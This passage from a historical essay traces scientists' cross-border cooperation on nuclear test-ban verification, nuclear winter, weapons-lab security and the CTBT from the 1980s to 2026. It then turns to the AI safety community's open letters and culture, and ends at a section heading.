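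According to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project was meant mainly to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, and also to improve estimates of Soviet yields. High-frequency seismometers at the permanent stations were to be placed in boreholes 300 feet (about 90 metres) deep and be sensitive enough to detect an explosion of a few tons at the test site. The NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

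High frequencies were important because they made it easier to detect the kind of muffled explosion that Latter had proposed in 1959. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a large enough cavity makes the signal about 70 times weaker at low frequencies, but probably only 7 to 10 times weaker at high frequencies. High-frequency waves fade quickly with distance, however, so seismologists needed stations inside the Soviet Union to record them well. Before they had such stations, their nearest data came from Iran, Afghanistan and India. Waves travelling there from the test site cross geologically active regions, according to the research grant listed by Grantome.

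The stations had no nuclear tests to record at first, because Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing in August 1985. They recorded earthquakes, background noise and chemical explosions. In September 1987 the two sides set off three charges of known size in Kazakhstan. Two charges of nine tons each produced magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, but one of 20 tons produced only 2.7 because it blew out of the ground, according to the table in Khalturin and colleagues. Anyone judging by magnitude alone would have thought the largest charge was the smallest. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded one of the nine-ton explosions, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at about the same time.

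These results did not settle how small a test a network could monitor. Charles Archambeau, the NRDC's chief technical adviser, argued that high-frequency data would allow a much lower limit. Other seismologists doubted that conditions near one test site would hold across the whole Soviet Union. The two camps now disagreed about how far to extend measurements that Americans and Soviets had made together, whereas in 1959 the scientists had split by nationality over which readings to count.

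The American government made the project's work in the United States harder. Soviet seismologists came in November 1986 to help choose sites around the Nevada test range, but the administration would let them visit the sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring device. The Soviet Academy said the seismologists were the wrong people for such a demonstration, and the NRDC chose the sites without them. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticised the project.

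In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council credits its project with this vote, saying that several moderate members took the agreement as a sign that the Soviet attitude to inspection had changed. The NRDC was describing its own success while seeking public support, but its explanation is plausible, because secrecy had been the main objection to trusting the Soviet Union and American scientists were now living beside its test site. The project had little effect on policy, however, as negotiators for the two houses dropped the measure that autumn.

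Amramina and Pilipenko go much further in *The Soviet-American Project*, a history in Russian. They write that the official negotiations resumed because the experiment had succeeded and the Soviet Union was found not to have exceeded the limit. The timing fits, since the two governments began new talks on testing in November 1987. But the finding about the limit owed more to statistical studies of past tests than to the Kazakh stations. The project's clearest achievement was showing that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments on its territory. In the negotiations up to 1963, it had treated them as an opening for espionage.

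### The governments measure each other's tests

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests with its own system, CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole next to the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into the second hole. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons.

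In December 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let the Americans try the system, and the two governments arranged the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American specialists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each team worked beside the bomb shaft with its own equipment. The countries also had seismic records of both explosions, so they could compare the on-site and seismic measurements. One later seismic analysis put the Soviet explosion at about 112 kilotons.

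The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that CORRTEX was necessary. Once experts had calibrated the Soviet site, ordinary seismology could be about as accurate, without requiring foreigners at every large test. CORRTEX also could not reveal a secret test, because foreigners had to know the time and place in advance to use it. The administration's preference for it therefore suited a government willing to verify the old limit but not wanting a lower one. Still, the experiment removed the administration's own objection to the treaty. In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that allowed such measurements for planned tests above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty that September by 98 votes to none, sixteen years after it was signed.

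Soviet evidence later supported the seismologists who had argued for a large correction. *Historic Soviet nuclear test site offers insights for today's nuclear monitoring* (2008) describes how researchers became able to check Western estimates against the test site's records. In *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020) report that their new relation between magnitude and yield at Semipalatinsk fits the figures Russia released in the early 1990s remarkably well. It also starts from a much higher magnitude than the Nevada relation.

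In July 1989, private scientists tried a different kind of measurement aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* on the Black Sea. The two governments were negotiating limits on long-range nuclear weapons, and American officials maintained that nobody could verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea because they looked the same as conventional ones. An NRDC team placed a gamma-ray detector on a launch tube holding a nuclear-armed missile and recorded gamma rays at the energies characteristic of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Soviet scientists flew a neutron detector past the ship in a helicopter and picked up the warhead from several tens of metres away.

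The Black Sea experiment proved that inspectors with simple equipment could find an unshielded warhead, but not that they could find one shielded by a navy that wanted to cheat. American naval officers also did not want Soviet inspectors on their ships, however good the detector. The scientists had weakened one argument against limiting sea-launched cruise missiles, but the START treaty of 1991 left those missiles out, and the two governments merely declared how many they planned to deploy.

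### Nuclear winter, which nobody could measure

The seismologists' disputes ended, or at least narrowed, when both sides could measure an explosion. The American and Soviet scientists who studied the effects of nuclear war on the climate could not test their predictions this way. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published an article in *Science* about what they called nuclear winter. They argued that soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and absorb sunlight before it reached the ground. They calculated that after an exchange of several thousand megatons, temperatures in the middle of continents might fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities might cause severe cold.

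Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to break up the smoke, no seasons and no oceans to warm the land. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov used a three-dimensional model and also found severe cooling. His model came from the United States and he took his smoke quantities from American work, so his result was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published results from a model that included winds and the oceans' heat. They found a much smaller drop in temperature, more like the start of autumn than winter, and thought a global freeze extremely unlikely. They still thought the cooling could do harm, because a few cold weeks in summer can destroy a harvest. In 1990 Turco, Sagan and their co-authors revised their own estimate to an average midsummer cooling of 10 to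 20 °C over land in the northern mid-latitudes. Scientists still disagree, mostly about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise.

Critics accused Sagan of advocacy. He had described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a popular magazine, nearly two months before the article in *Science* appeared. In *Foreign Affairs* he then used the results to argue that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level at which a war might set off the cooling. That threshold was one of his least certain results, so it was a poor basis for a numerical limit on weapons. His defenders could reply that about a hundred scientists had examined the work at a meeting that spring, and that waiting for certainty made little sense when a war could begin at any time.

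Sagan's group partly passes Haas's test for an epistemic community, because its members lowered their figures when the evidence changed, although they still called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. The Pentagon drew a different policy conclusion from the same science. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress that severe climatic effects were possible, and cited this as another reason for deterrence and for President Reagan's missile defence programme.

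### Why Gorbachev listened

Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that the work of Soviet and American scientists on nuclear winter had been a strong motive for him to act. This is a politician's recollection from about fifteen years later, and he had a reputation to protect. But he did have scientists close to him, including Velikhov, who advised him on arms control while also dealing with the NRDC. Velikhov therefore carried ideas and proposals between the American scientists and the Soviet leader. Few accounts of Pugwash in the 1960s identify such a direct connection.

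The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel explains Gorbachev's foreign policy by the timing of his rise to power. Researchers at Moscow's Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO) had developed many of the ideas behind the policy by the 1960s, but Soviet institutions kept them from the leadership. By the mid-1980s relations with the West were in crisis, and Gorbachev was looking for alternatives. Alexander Yakovlev and Yevgeny Primakov, who had both directed IMEMO, became his advisers. Checkel adds that many people can promote ideas in an open political system but struggle to make their influence last, while in a centralised system few get a hearing but those who do can change policy quickly.

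Evangelista reaches a similar conclusion about closed states but gives foreigners a larger role. He argues that Western scientists and physicians supplied information and ideas that Soviet society did not produce freely, and that they encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones. One of his cases is Gorbachev's suspension of nuclear tests, announced in July 1985. According to a review by Herbert Abrams, Evangelista shows that the suspension did not originate with the defence or foreign ministries and came at least partly from people outside the government. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War had called for a suspension, and its Soviet co-founder, Yevgeny Chazov, was the Kremlin's leading heart specialist.

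Gorbachev suspended testing ten months before the NRDC agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused the suspension. It may have helped him extend the suspension, since he could point to the Americans in Kazakhstan as evidence that his offer was serious. Although he listened to scientists, he was unwilling to stop testing alone for long, and he resumed in February 1987 after the United States had refused to join him.

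Other historians and political scientists give ideas a minor role. *Russia and the Idea of the West* (*America*, 2001), a review of a book by Robert English, notes that much of the literature stresses economic decline and the burden of the arms race. Some American conservatives go further and claim that Reagan's military spending forced the Soviet Union to give way. Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a reason to want fewer weapons, but it does much less to explain why he let American scientists install seismometers next to his main test site, which saved him almost no money and which previous leaders had refused to allow.

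But Gorbachev had a political reason to approve the agreement. The Reagan administration said that Soviet secrecy made a test ban unverifiable, and the agreement embarrassed it in front of Congress with very little harm to Soviet security. A cynical leader might have made the same choice, though he would still have needed someone to suggest it and foreign scientists willing to come. The experts therefore probably shaped the form of the Soviet concession more than the decision to seek an agreement. Checkel's account of the timing fits this best. Similar scientists had made similar arguments to Brezhnev, who didn't act on them in his testing policy.

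### The Group of Scientific Experts

Other seismologists had been working on a total ban since the 1970s in a little-known committee, the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the group to a meeting in Geneva in July 1973. Two young researchers from the Swedish defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left the meeting convinced that occasional conferences would never produce a monitoring system. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976 the main disarmament negotiating forum in Geneva established one, and experts from both military alliances and from neutral countries joined it.

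The group's mandate was limited to specifying a worldwide network of stations, a way of sending their data, and centres to process it. The group was not to say whether governments should ban tests or whether any country had cheated. Its members divided the data into two levels. Level I was a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and amplitude. Level II was mainly the full recording of the wave, which a centre would request only for events of special interest. A station might report ten or more signals a day at Level I, in messages short enough for the telex lines of the world's weather services.

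The group tested its design on natural earthquakes in three stages:

- In 1984 stations exchanged mostly Level I measurements over the weather network.
- In 1991 they added the full recordings over faster links, at about three megabytes a day. As in 1984, up to four experimental centres processed the data, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia.
- From January 1995 to February 2000 they ran a prototype of a single international data centre. The plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations.

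Better computers explain part of the progress between 1984 and 1991, but politics mattered too. Full seismic recordings reveal much more about a country's territory than a list of arrival times. Seismologists could prepare to exchange these recordings, but they needed Moscow's approval to begin. The Soviet delegation proposed such exchanges in August 1986, three months after the agreement with the NRDC.

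Using earthquakes was convenient, and it also let members compare instruments and correct one another's errors without defending a national position. When American and Soviet experts disagreed about readings in 1959, each reading affected how many inspections their governments would have to accept. An earthquake in Chile put no government under suspicion. Members also came to know each other. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) recorded the group's 32nd session that August, and Console, who attended for Italy from the start, has photographs of the Soviet seismologist O. Kedrov at sessions from 1978 to 1989. An American member, Donald Springer, gave a reception at his hotel at every session. By Cross's measures, this community was far more cohesive than the one that met in 1959.

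Governments began negotiating a complete ban in January 1994, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The treaty follows the group's design closely. It provides for 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously to a single international data centre in Vienna, and 120 auxiliary stations that send data on request. Its designers used the seismic network as the model for the networks that detect sound in the air and oceans and sample radioactive particles. The total of 170 seismic stations happens to match the number of land posts that experts proposed in 1958.

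The treaty also settled who decides whether an event was a nuclear test, a question the scientists of 1958 had left open. The data centre sends its results to all members, and each government makes its own judgement. An inspection requires the votes of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council.

*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the group with keeping the idea of a complete ban alive when there was "little or no political appetite" for one. The group clearly influenced the monitoring system, because its members designed and tested the main features before diplomats wrote them into the treaty. It had much less influence on the decision to have a treaty. The group had existed for almost eighteen years when negotiations started. By then the Cold War had ended, Russia and the United States had stopped testing, and the nuclear powers wanted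 other countries to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Countries might still have agreed on a treaty without the group, but the negotiators would have taken longer or settled for weaker monitoring. In 2024 Brazil and Norway were consulting other countries on a similar group for nuclear disarmament, which VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) describes.

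### Why the Senate rejected the treaty

President Clinton signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, but ratification needed 67 votes in the Senate. On 13 October 1999 it got 48, with 51 senators against. Many scientists had campaigned for ratification. Thirty-two American Nobel laureates in physics signed a letter in favour, and the country's main societies of geophysicists and seismologists said jointly that they were confident the monitoring would meet the treaty's goals.

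That confidence had limits, which the Office of Technology Assessment had set out in 1988. Its estimates concern a country that tries to hide its tests:

| Size of explosion | What monitoring could achieve in 1988 |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | High confidence, even with stations only outside the Soviet Union |
| 1–2 to 10 kilotons | Possible with stations throughout the country and strict rules on large chemical explosions; most experts thought about 5 kilotons realistic |
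| Below 1–2 kilotons | A dense network might detect a muffled explosion, but could not confidently identify it |
| No tests at all | Some explosions would always be too small to monitor with high confidence |

Seismologists had made progress since then, including on mining blasts, which some had feared would overwhelm the network with signals that looked like small nuclear tests. Khalturin and colleagues found about a hundredth as many detectable blasts as these predictions implied. Mining companies usually fire their charges in a rapid sequence, and the resulting waves are typically 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than those from a single well-buried explosion of the same size. But a ban with no minimum yield could never be fully verifiable, and opponents in the Senate emphasized this. Supporters answered that a test too small to detect would have little military use.

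The other main objection was that, without tests, the United States would have to rely on computer simulations and laboratory experiments to make sure that its ageing warheads still worked. JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the government, had concluded in 1995 that this was feasible, and Clinton had relied on its advice when he decided to seek a total ban. The directors of the three weapons laboratories were more hesitant when they testified days before the vote, and said it would take years to prove the new methods. The laboratories had an interest in raising doubts, which brought them research money, but their directors were also responsible for the warheads. Senators who wanted to vote no could cite the directors' testimony against the Nobel laureates.

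The way the vote came about suggests that many senators were not waiting for technical advice. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had held up the treaty for two years. When Democrats demanded action, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered a vote within about two weeks. Sixty-two senators, including many Republicans, signed a letter asking to postpone it, but a small group of Republicans blocked a delay. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty. The Senate had tried Clinton on impeachment charges a few months earlier, and few Republicans wanted to hand him a success.

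In Moscow in 1986, Velikhov had to convince only one leader. American supporters of the test ban could speak to any senator, but so could six former secretaries of defense who opposed it, and a third of the Senate was enough to defeat the treaty. This contrast supports Checkel and Evangelista's views on open and closed states. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific countries, including the United States, ratify it.

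## Cooperation between nuclear laboratories and the loss of expert contacts, 1992–2026

While diplomats were working towards a complete ban on nuclear tests, the people who designed American and Russian nuclear weapons began to work together. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left behind thousands of nuclear weapons and the material for tens of thousands more, according to Physics Today's review of the book *Doomed to Cooperate*. Tens of thousands of experts had sensitive knowledge, and Russia struggled to pay many of them. American officials now worried less about a Soviet attack than about somebody stealing a weapon, selling plutonium or going to work on another country's bomb.

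Some of the scientists had met while jointly measuring nuclear tests in 1988, and PONARS Eurasia's *Doomed to Cooperate* traces the idea of laboratory cooperation to that period. In 1992 Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, first visited Russia's two main weapons institutes, the counterparts of Los Alamos and Livermore. About two decades of joint work followed. Hecker later edited the book, in which participants from both countries describe their work. A review from Harvard's Belfer Center calls it by far the most comprehensive of only a handful of sources, so most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from participants who were proud of it.

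### Joint physics, then guarded plutonium

The laboratories began with basic science, including a project that used explosives to generate powerful electrical pulses for fusion research. Hecker thought science was the best place to start because both sides wanted the results, and because people who had run an experiment together would find it easier to discuss how well they guarded their plutonium.

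The security work consisted mainly of protecting, controlling and accounting for material that could be used in a bomb. Protection means fences, sensors and alarms. Control limits who can reach the material, and accounting means measuring it often enough to notice if any is missing. Instruments can do much of the measuring from outside a closed container, by detecting radiation that passes through its walls.

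These scientists influenced events more directly than the advisers of the 1960s had, because they and their colleagues looked after the weapons and material themselves and didn't have to persuade a minister to adopt a theory. In the book's *Epilogue*, Hecker reports that nearly 25 years passed with no serious nuclear accident in the Russian weapons complex, no stolen weapons, "only minimal loss of nuclear material" and little leakage of expertise. This is a good record, but the epilogue gives no figures for the buildings secured or the material accounted for, and Hecker helped to found the programme. The United States was also paying for security through a larger government programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction, and Russian officials had their own reasons to prevent thefts, so nobody can say how many accidents, thefts or leaks the laboratories prevented.

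*Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, examines the origins of the cooperation and treats the scientists as an epistemic community. It finds that they defined the two countries' early interests in the chaotic period after the Soviet collapse, when governments were unsure what to do. This fits Haas's view that uncertainty gives experts a chance to influence policy. Contacts from before the end of the Cold War were among the biggest reasons for the early success, so the meetings of the 1980s had a value that nobody could have measured at the time.

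The thesis and Hecker give different reasons for the decline in cooperation. The thesis attributes it to the Russian scientists' loss of resources and to bureaucratic interests, which deepened existing divisions among the experts. Hecker blames the governments. In his account, Washington wanted to keep working on security but withheld approval for science and nuclear energy projects, while Moscow wanted those projects and had lost interest in security work at its own sites. Each government treated what the other wanted as a favour. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists or to let them attend each other's conferences.

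Hecker himself says the cooperation had been waning for a decade before that, so the crisis cannot fully explain the decline. The programme began as help for institutes that could not pay their staff, and it was bound to look less attractive to Russia once the state could pay them again.

### The exchange with China

American and Chinese weapons scientists also met in these years, building on personal contacts that went back decades. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces these contacts to two young physicists, Ray Nix and Yang Fujia, who worked in the same group in Copenhagen in 1964. Nix went to Los Alamos, and Yang returned to Shanghai, where he kept close ties to the Chinese bomb programme. In the early 1980s Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to tour the Chinese test site at Lop Nur.

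Agnew took home rock samples because American analysts wanted to know how the ground at Lop Nur transmitted seismic waves. They had the same problem with the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. AFSA, the American diplomats' association, reports that what visitors learned about the geology and depth of the Chinese tunnels later allowed the United States to estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely.

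In 1994 Yang advised Hecker to come to China either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". A scientist could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, but an official would have to go through a military commission in Beijing. That October Hecker and four colleagues spent several days with the academy's scientists at their main site in Mianyang and found them candid and curious. Hecker learned much later that the academy had exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur the same week.

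Prindle (1998), a project manager at the Sandia weapons laboratory, explains in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that no officials took part in the exchanges, but a committee from six parts of the American government supervised them. The State Department initially limited the programme to arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The programme had far less money than the Russian one, and none of it went to China, since each side contributed equipment and work. Hecker had wanted a freer programme, and complains that Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers because of the supervision.

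The exchange produced five major workshops in its first two years. At one, in August 1997, Americans explained how their laboratories help control exports of nuclear technology. Eighteen Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to Beijing to attend. One of the academy's representatives said afterwards that his colleagues knew the critical technologies and that "the government has to listen to us". The government issued new export rules that same week, so the workshop can hardly have shaped them, but it may have helped the scientists claim a role in enforcing them.

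The main project was a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998, in which both sides protected and measured real nuclear material in a vault. The Chinese refused a joint study of seismic signals from mining. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests reasonably feared, given what the Americans had done with Agnew's rocks, that the data would help foreigners work out the yields of past explosions.

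### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese man had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine warhead, and some information about six other American warheads.

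The Cox committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads and alleged that it had used the scientific exchanges to obtain secrets. In March 1999, two months before the committee's public report, *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. The laboratory then fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Richard Shelby, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for a legislative "tourniquet" on foreign scientists' visits to the laboratories. The Arms Control Association's *Don't Let Furor From Cox Report Undermine U.S.-Russian Cooperation* warned that this could severely restrict the work with Russia too.

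The Arms Control Association reported that the Chinese government denied stealing anything and said that ample information on American weapons was public. But a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the Director of Central Intelligence, found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its later weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate assessment of the value of the laboratory contacts, but the American government never made a definite one.

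The dates count against the accusation that the exchange programme was the source, since the evidence reached the CIA in 1995 and the programme's workshops did not begin until 1996. However, Chinese scientists had visited Los Alamos since the 1970s, so the dates do not rule out earlier contacts as the source. In *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, Marco Di Capua replies that elaborate controls governed the programme from the start. His chapter is part of a critical assessment that Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues published at Stanford in December 1999.

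Cooperation between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories stopped and has not resumed. By 2004 the Chinese side was willing to restart it, but General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in the Chinese weapons programme, wanted a letter stating that the past exchanges had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Qian cared about "beneficial" because the Cox Report had embarrassed his scientists at home, where even relatives apparently believed they had copied their bombs.

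### Was the contact worth the risk?

Critics of scientific contact with a rival worry about stolen documents. They also argue that contact helps the weaker side more and gives the rival's weapons programme respectability it has not earned.

Hecker's own evidence strengthens the argument about unequal benefit. He believes China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than it wanted particular secrets, and that it then rebuilt its weapons academy largely on the American model, with strong basic science, large computers and its own graduate school. Physical security and classification can't protect that kind of knowledge. Hu Side, a former head of the academy, told him that cooperation would let China improve its science more cheaply. China had more to learn, having carried out about 45 nuclear tests compared with 1,054 by the United States.

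But the Chinese could learn most of this elsewhere. They read American publications, sent students to American universities, and worked with the Russian weapons institutes from 1992 until at least 2020. Ending the American exchange therefore deprived China of little, while the United States lost one of its few views of the Chinese weapons complex. The American embassy had described the exchange as its "only inroad" into the military side. Panofsky's basic complaint in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* was that the Cox Report alleged losses without weighing them against any gains.

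The Americans were also interested in intelligence. Of the five who visited Lop Nur in 1990, two were weapons scientists and three worked with intelligence. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, concludes from three cases between 1955 and 1966 that nuclear cooperation between great powers lasts longer when neither side thinks it is losing ground to the other, when leaders think decades ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. He also warns against inspections so intrusive that they become spying. The exchange with China did not meet the first condition, at least in Congress's view.

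The objection about respectability is harder to judge. During his tour, Chinese specialists asked Agnew for help with the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. American officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. Agnew thought this short-sighted, because everyone is safer if nobody can set off a Chinese bomb without permission. Someone who wants China to have fewer bombs could answer that safer weapons are also easier to keep and deploy. Helping to guard plutonium raises this difficulty much less, because theft endangers both governments whatever their relations.

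Such cooperation continued with China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved the protection of radioactive material totalling seven million curies at 11 facilities near the venues. A joint training centre for nuclear security opened in Beijing in 2016. Hecker thinks the weapons sites benefited indirectly, but he cannot be sure because the Americans lost contact with those sites in 1999.

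### Fewer meetings, less money, no treaty

After Hecker retired from Los Alamos in 2005, he joined Stanford University, where he could meet Chinese weapons scientists without asking for the letter General Qian wanted. His colleague John Lewis, a political scientist, had kept his own Chinese contacts throughout the Cox affair. From 2014 to 2022, they and their colleagues held workshops at Stanford's centre in Beijing on nuclear terrorism and North Korea, among other subjects. The Americans had to travel to China because it had severely restricted its experts' foreign travel after 2013. The pandemic later interrupted the series.

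Other American institutes ran Track 1.5 meetings with China, and Brad Roberts of Livermore reviewed several in 2020. According to Hecker's summary, Roberts found that the meetings helped each side understand the other's terms and doctrines but did little to reduce mistrust and produced no lasting changes in policy. In July 2026 Hecker described technical cooperation on nuclear matters as essentially nonexistent and Track 2 talks as limited. A new congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit its research, and Hecker finds it alarmingly similar to the Cox Report.

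Such meetings depend heavily on private foundations. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation paid for Stanford's workshops. *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, Gross's commentary for the research institute Pacific Forum, puts philanthropic spending on reducing nuclear risks at only $40–50 million a year and reports that MacArthur, which had provided roughly 30 per cent of the total, withdrew completely in 2024. If these approximate figures from a single source are right, the field lost about $12–15 million a year. Adjusted for inflation, that is about twice what the Natural Resources Defense Council expected to spend in the first year of its seismic project with the Soviet Academy.

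Official contacts shrank as well. The New START treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Gross calls the expiry both a symptom and a cause of declining expertise. It is doubtful that a lack of experts led to the expiry, since both countries still had plenty of people who could have drafted a successor treaty or carried out its inspections. Gross is more convincing on the expiry as a cause, because inspectors and analysts learned their skills by working on treaties and have few other places to practise. China, which has perhaps 600 nuclear weapons compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, has refused three-way negotiations.

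Scientists have responded partly by addressing the public. On 16 July 2025, the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear explosion, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago. According to Truthout's *Scientists Say Public Engagement and Pressure Are Key to Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2025), 129 laureates have signed the resulting declaration. The signatories ask governments to recommit to a halt in explosive testing and to expand nuclear diplomacy. They also ask China, Russia and the United States to recognise the link between offensive and defensive weapons and to forgo massive investment in missile defence. American scientists took the same argument to Udaipur in 1964.

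The organisers claim little for it so far. Brian Schmidt, a laureate in physics, said it had not yet "changed the dial". That October President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and was already planning a vast missile defence. Thomas Countryman, a former American diplomat, told Truthout that people who want more nuclear weapons now reach the leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing much more often than those who want to reduce the risk. The laureates are eminent, but few of the signatories can have access comparable to that of Wiesner and Millionshchikov in 1964, when Wiesner had recently left the White House and Millionshchikov had the Communist Party's confidence.

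### Keeping a channel open without governments

Russian and American experts outside government kept meeting after 2014. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation, and a Moscow institute published 51 proposals for joint projects, which are described in NTI's *The Importance of Bilateral U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation During Times of Political Turbulence*. More unofficial meetings led to a book, *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (Orlov and Semenov, 2021). These experts could stay in touch and exchange ideas, but private experts need a government's permission to work inside a reactor or weapons institute, so they could not continue the work that had made the laboratories' cooperation useful.

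The channel with China survived for a similar reason. Beijing stopped its weapons scientists from dealing with the American laboratories but let them meet professors, and Lewis didn't need permission from Washington. Hecker visited North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010 and discussed each trip afterwards in Beijing with Hu Side, who knew an early bomb programme from the inside. As a result, both men's governments received better assessments of the North Korean programme. Hecker briefed every American administration from George W. Bush's to Biden's, but concludes that he had little effect on their policies.

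Private experts can therefore keep talking as long as both governments tolerate it and someone pays for travel, but they can't make anyone on the other side act on what they discuss. The meetings may still be worth the money if the thesis on the Russian programme is right, because the contacts that proved so valuable in 1992 had produced rather little before then. The weakness of this argument is that it can justify any number of fruitless meetings.

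It also assumes that the same people, or successors who know them, will be available when governments want help. Some organisations are trying to train successors. *Assembling peace through dialogue* (2026), published by the British institute BASIC, reports on an eight-month project in which young researchers and Japanese students wrote papers on subjects including AI in nuclear decision-making. BASIC also runs an online network of more than 370 early-career experts from 78 countries. The network is much larger than Paul Doty's study group ever was, but few of its members are likely to work in a weapons laboratory or know anyone who does. The people who do work in one are getting older, and a physicist who was 50 when Washington and Moscow stopped authorising meetings was 62 by 2026.

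## AI experts and their private international dialogues, 2015–2026

While nuclear weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and China were losing touch with one another, AI researchers began to meet about the dangers of their own work. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, brought researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico. Many of them signed an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI reliable and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to fund such research. The institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. The 2017 meeting produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants. One is that developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety.

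The warnings reached a wide public in 2023. In an open letter in March, the same institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, signed it. So did the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not cover how AI might cause extinction or what governments should do about it, so people who disagreed on both could sign.

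### Who belongs to the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's culture in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They trace it to the ideas of existential risk, AI safety itself and effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to do the most good with limited resources. Members spread these ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, describes the culture in its notice of a talk by Ahmed as one that fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. The community's members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, which assures them a continuing voice in the debate.

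The physicists who argued about missile defence had trained in a discipline much older than the bomb. People who enter AI safety through a career adviser or a forum, by contrast, may pick up as part of their training the belief that AI could end humanity. By Cross's measures this should make the community cohesive, but agreement among people who joined partly because of their beliefs is weak evidence that the beliefs are true. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that these researchers left academia's problems behind by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths too.

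### Haas's four features

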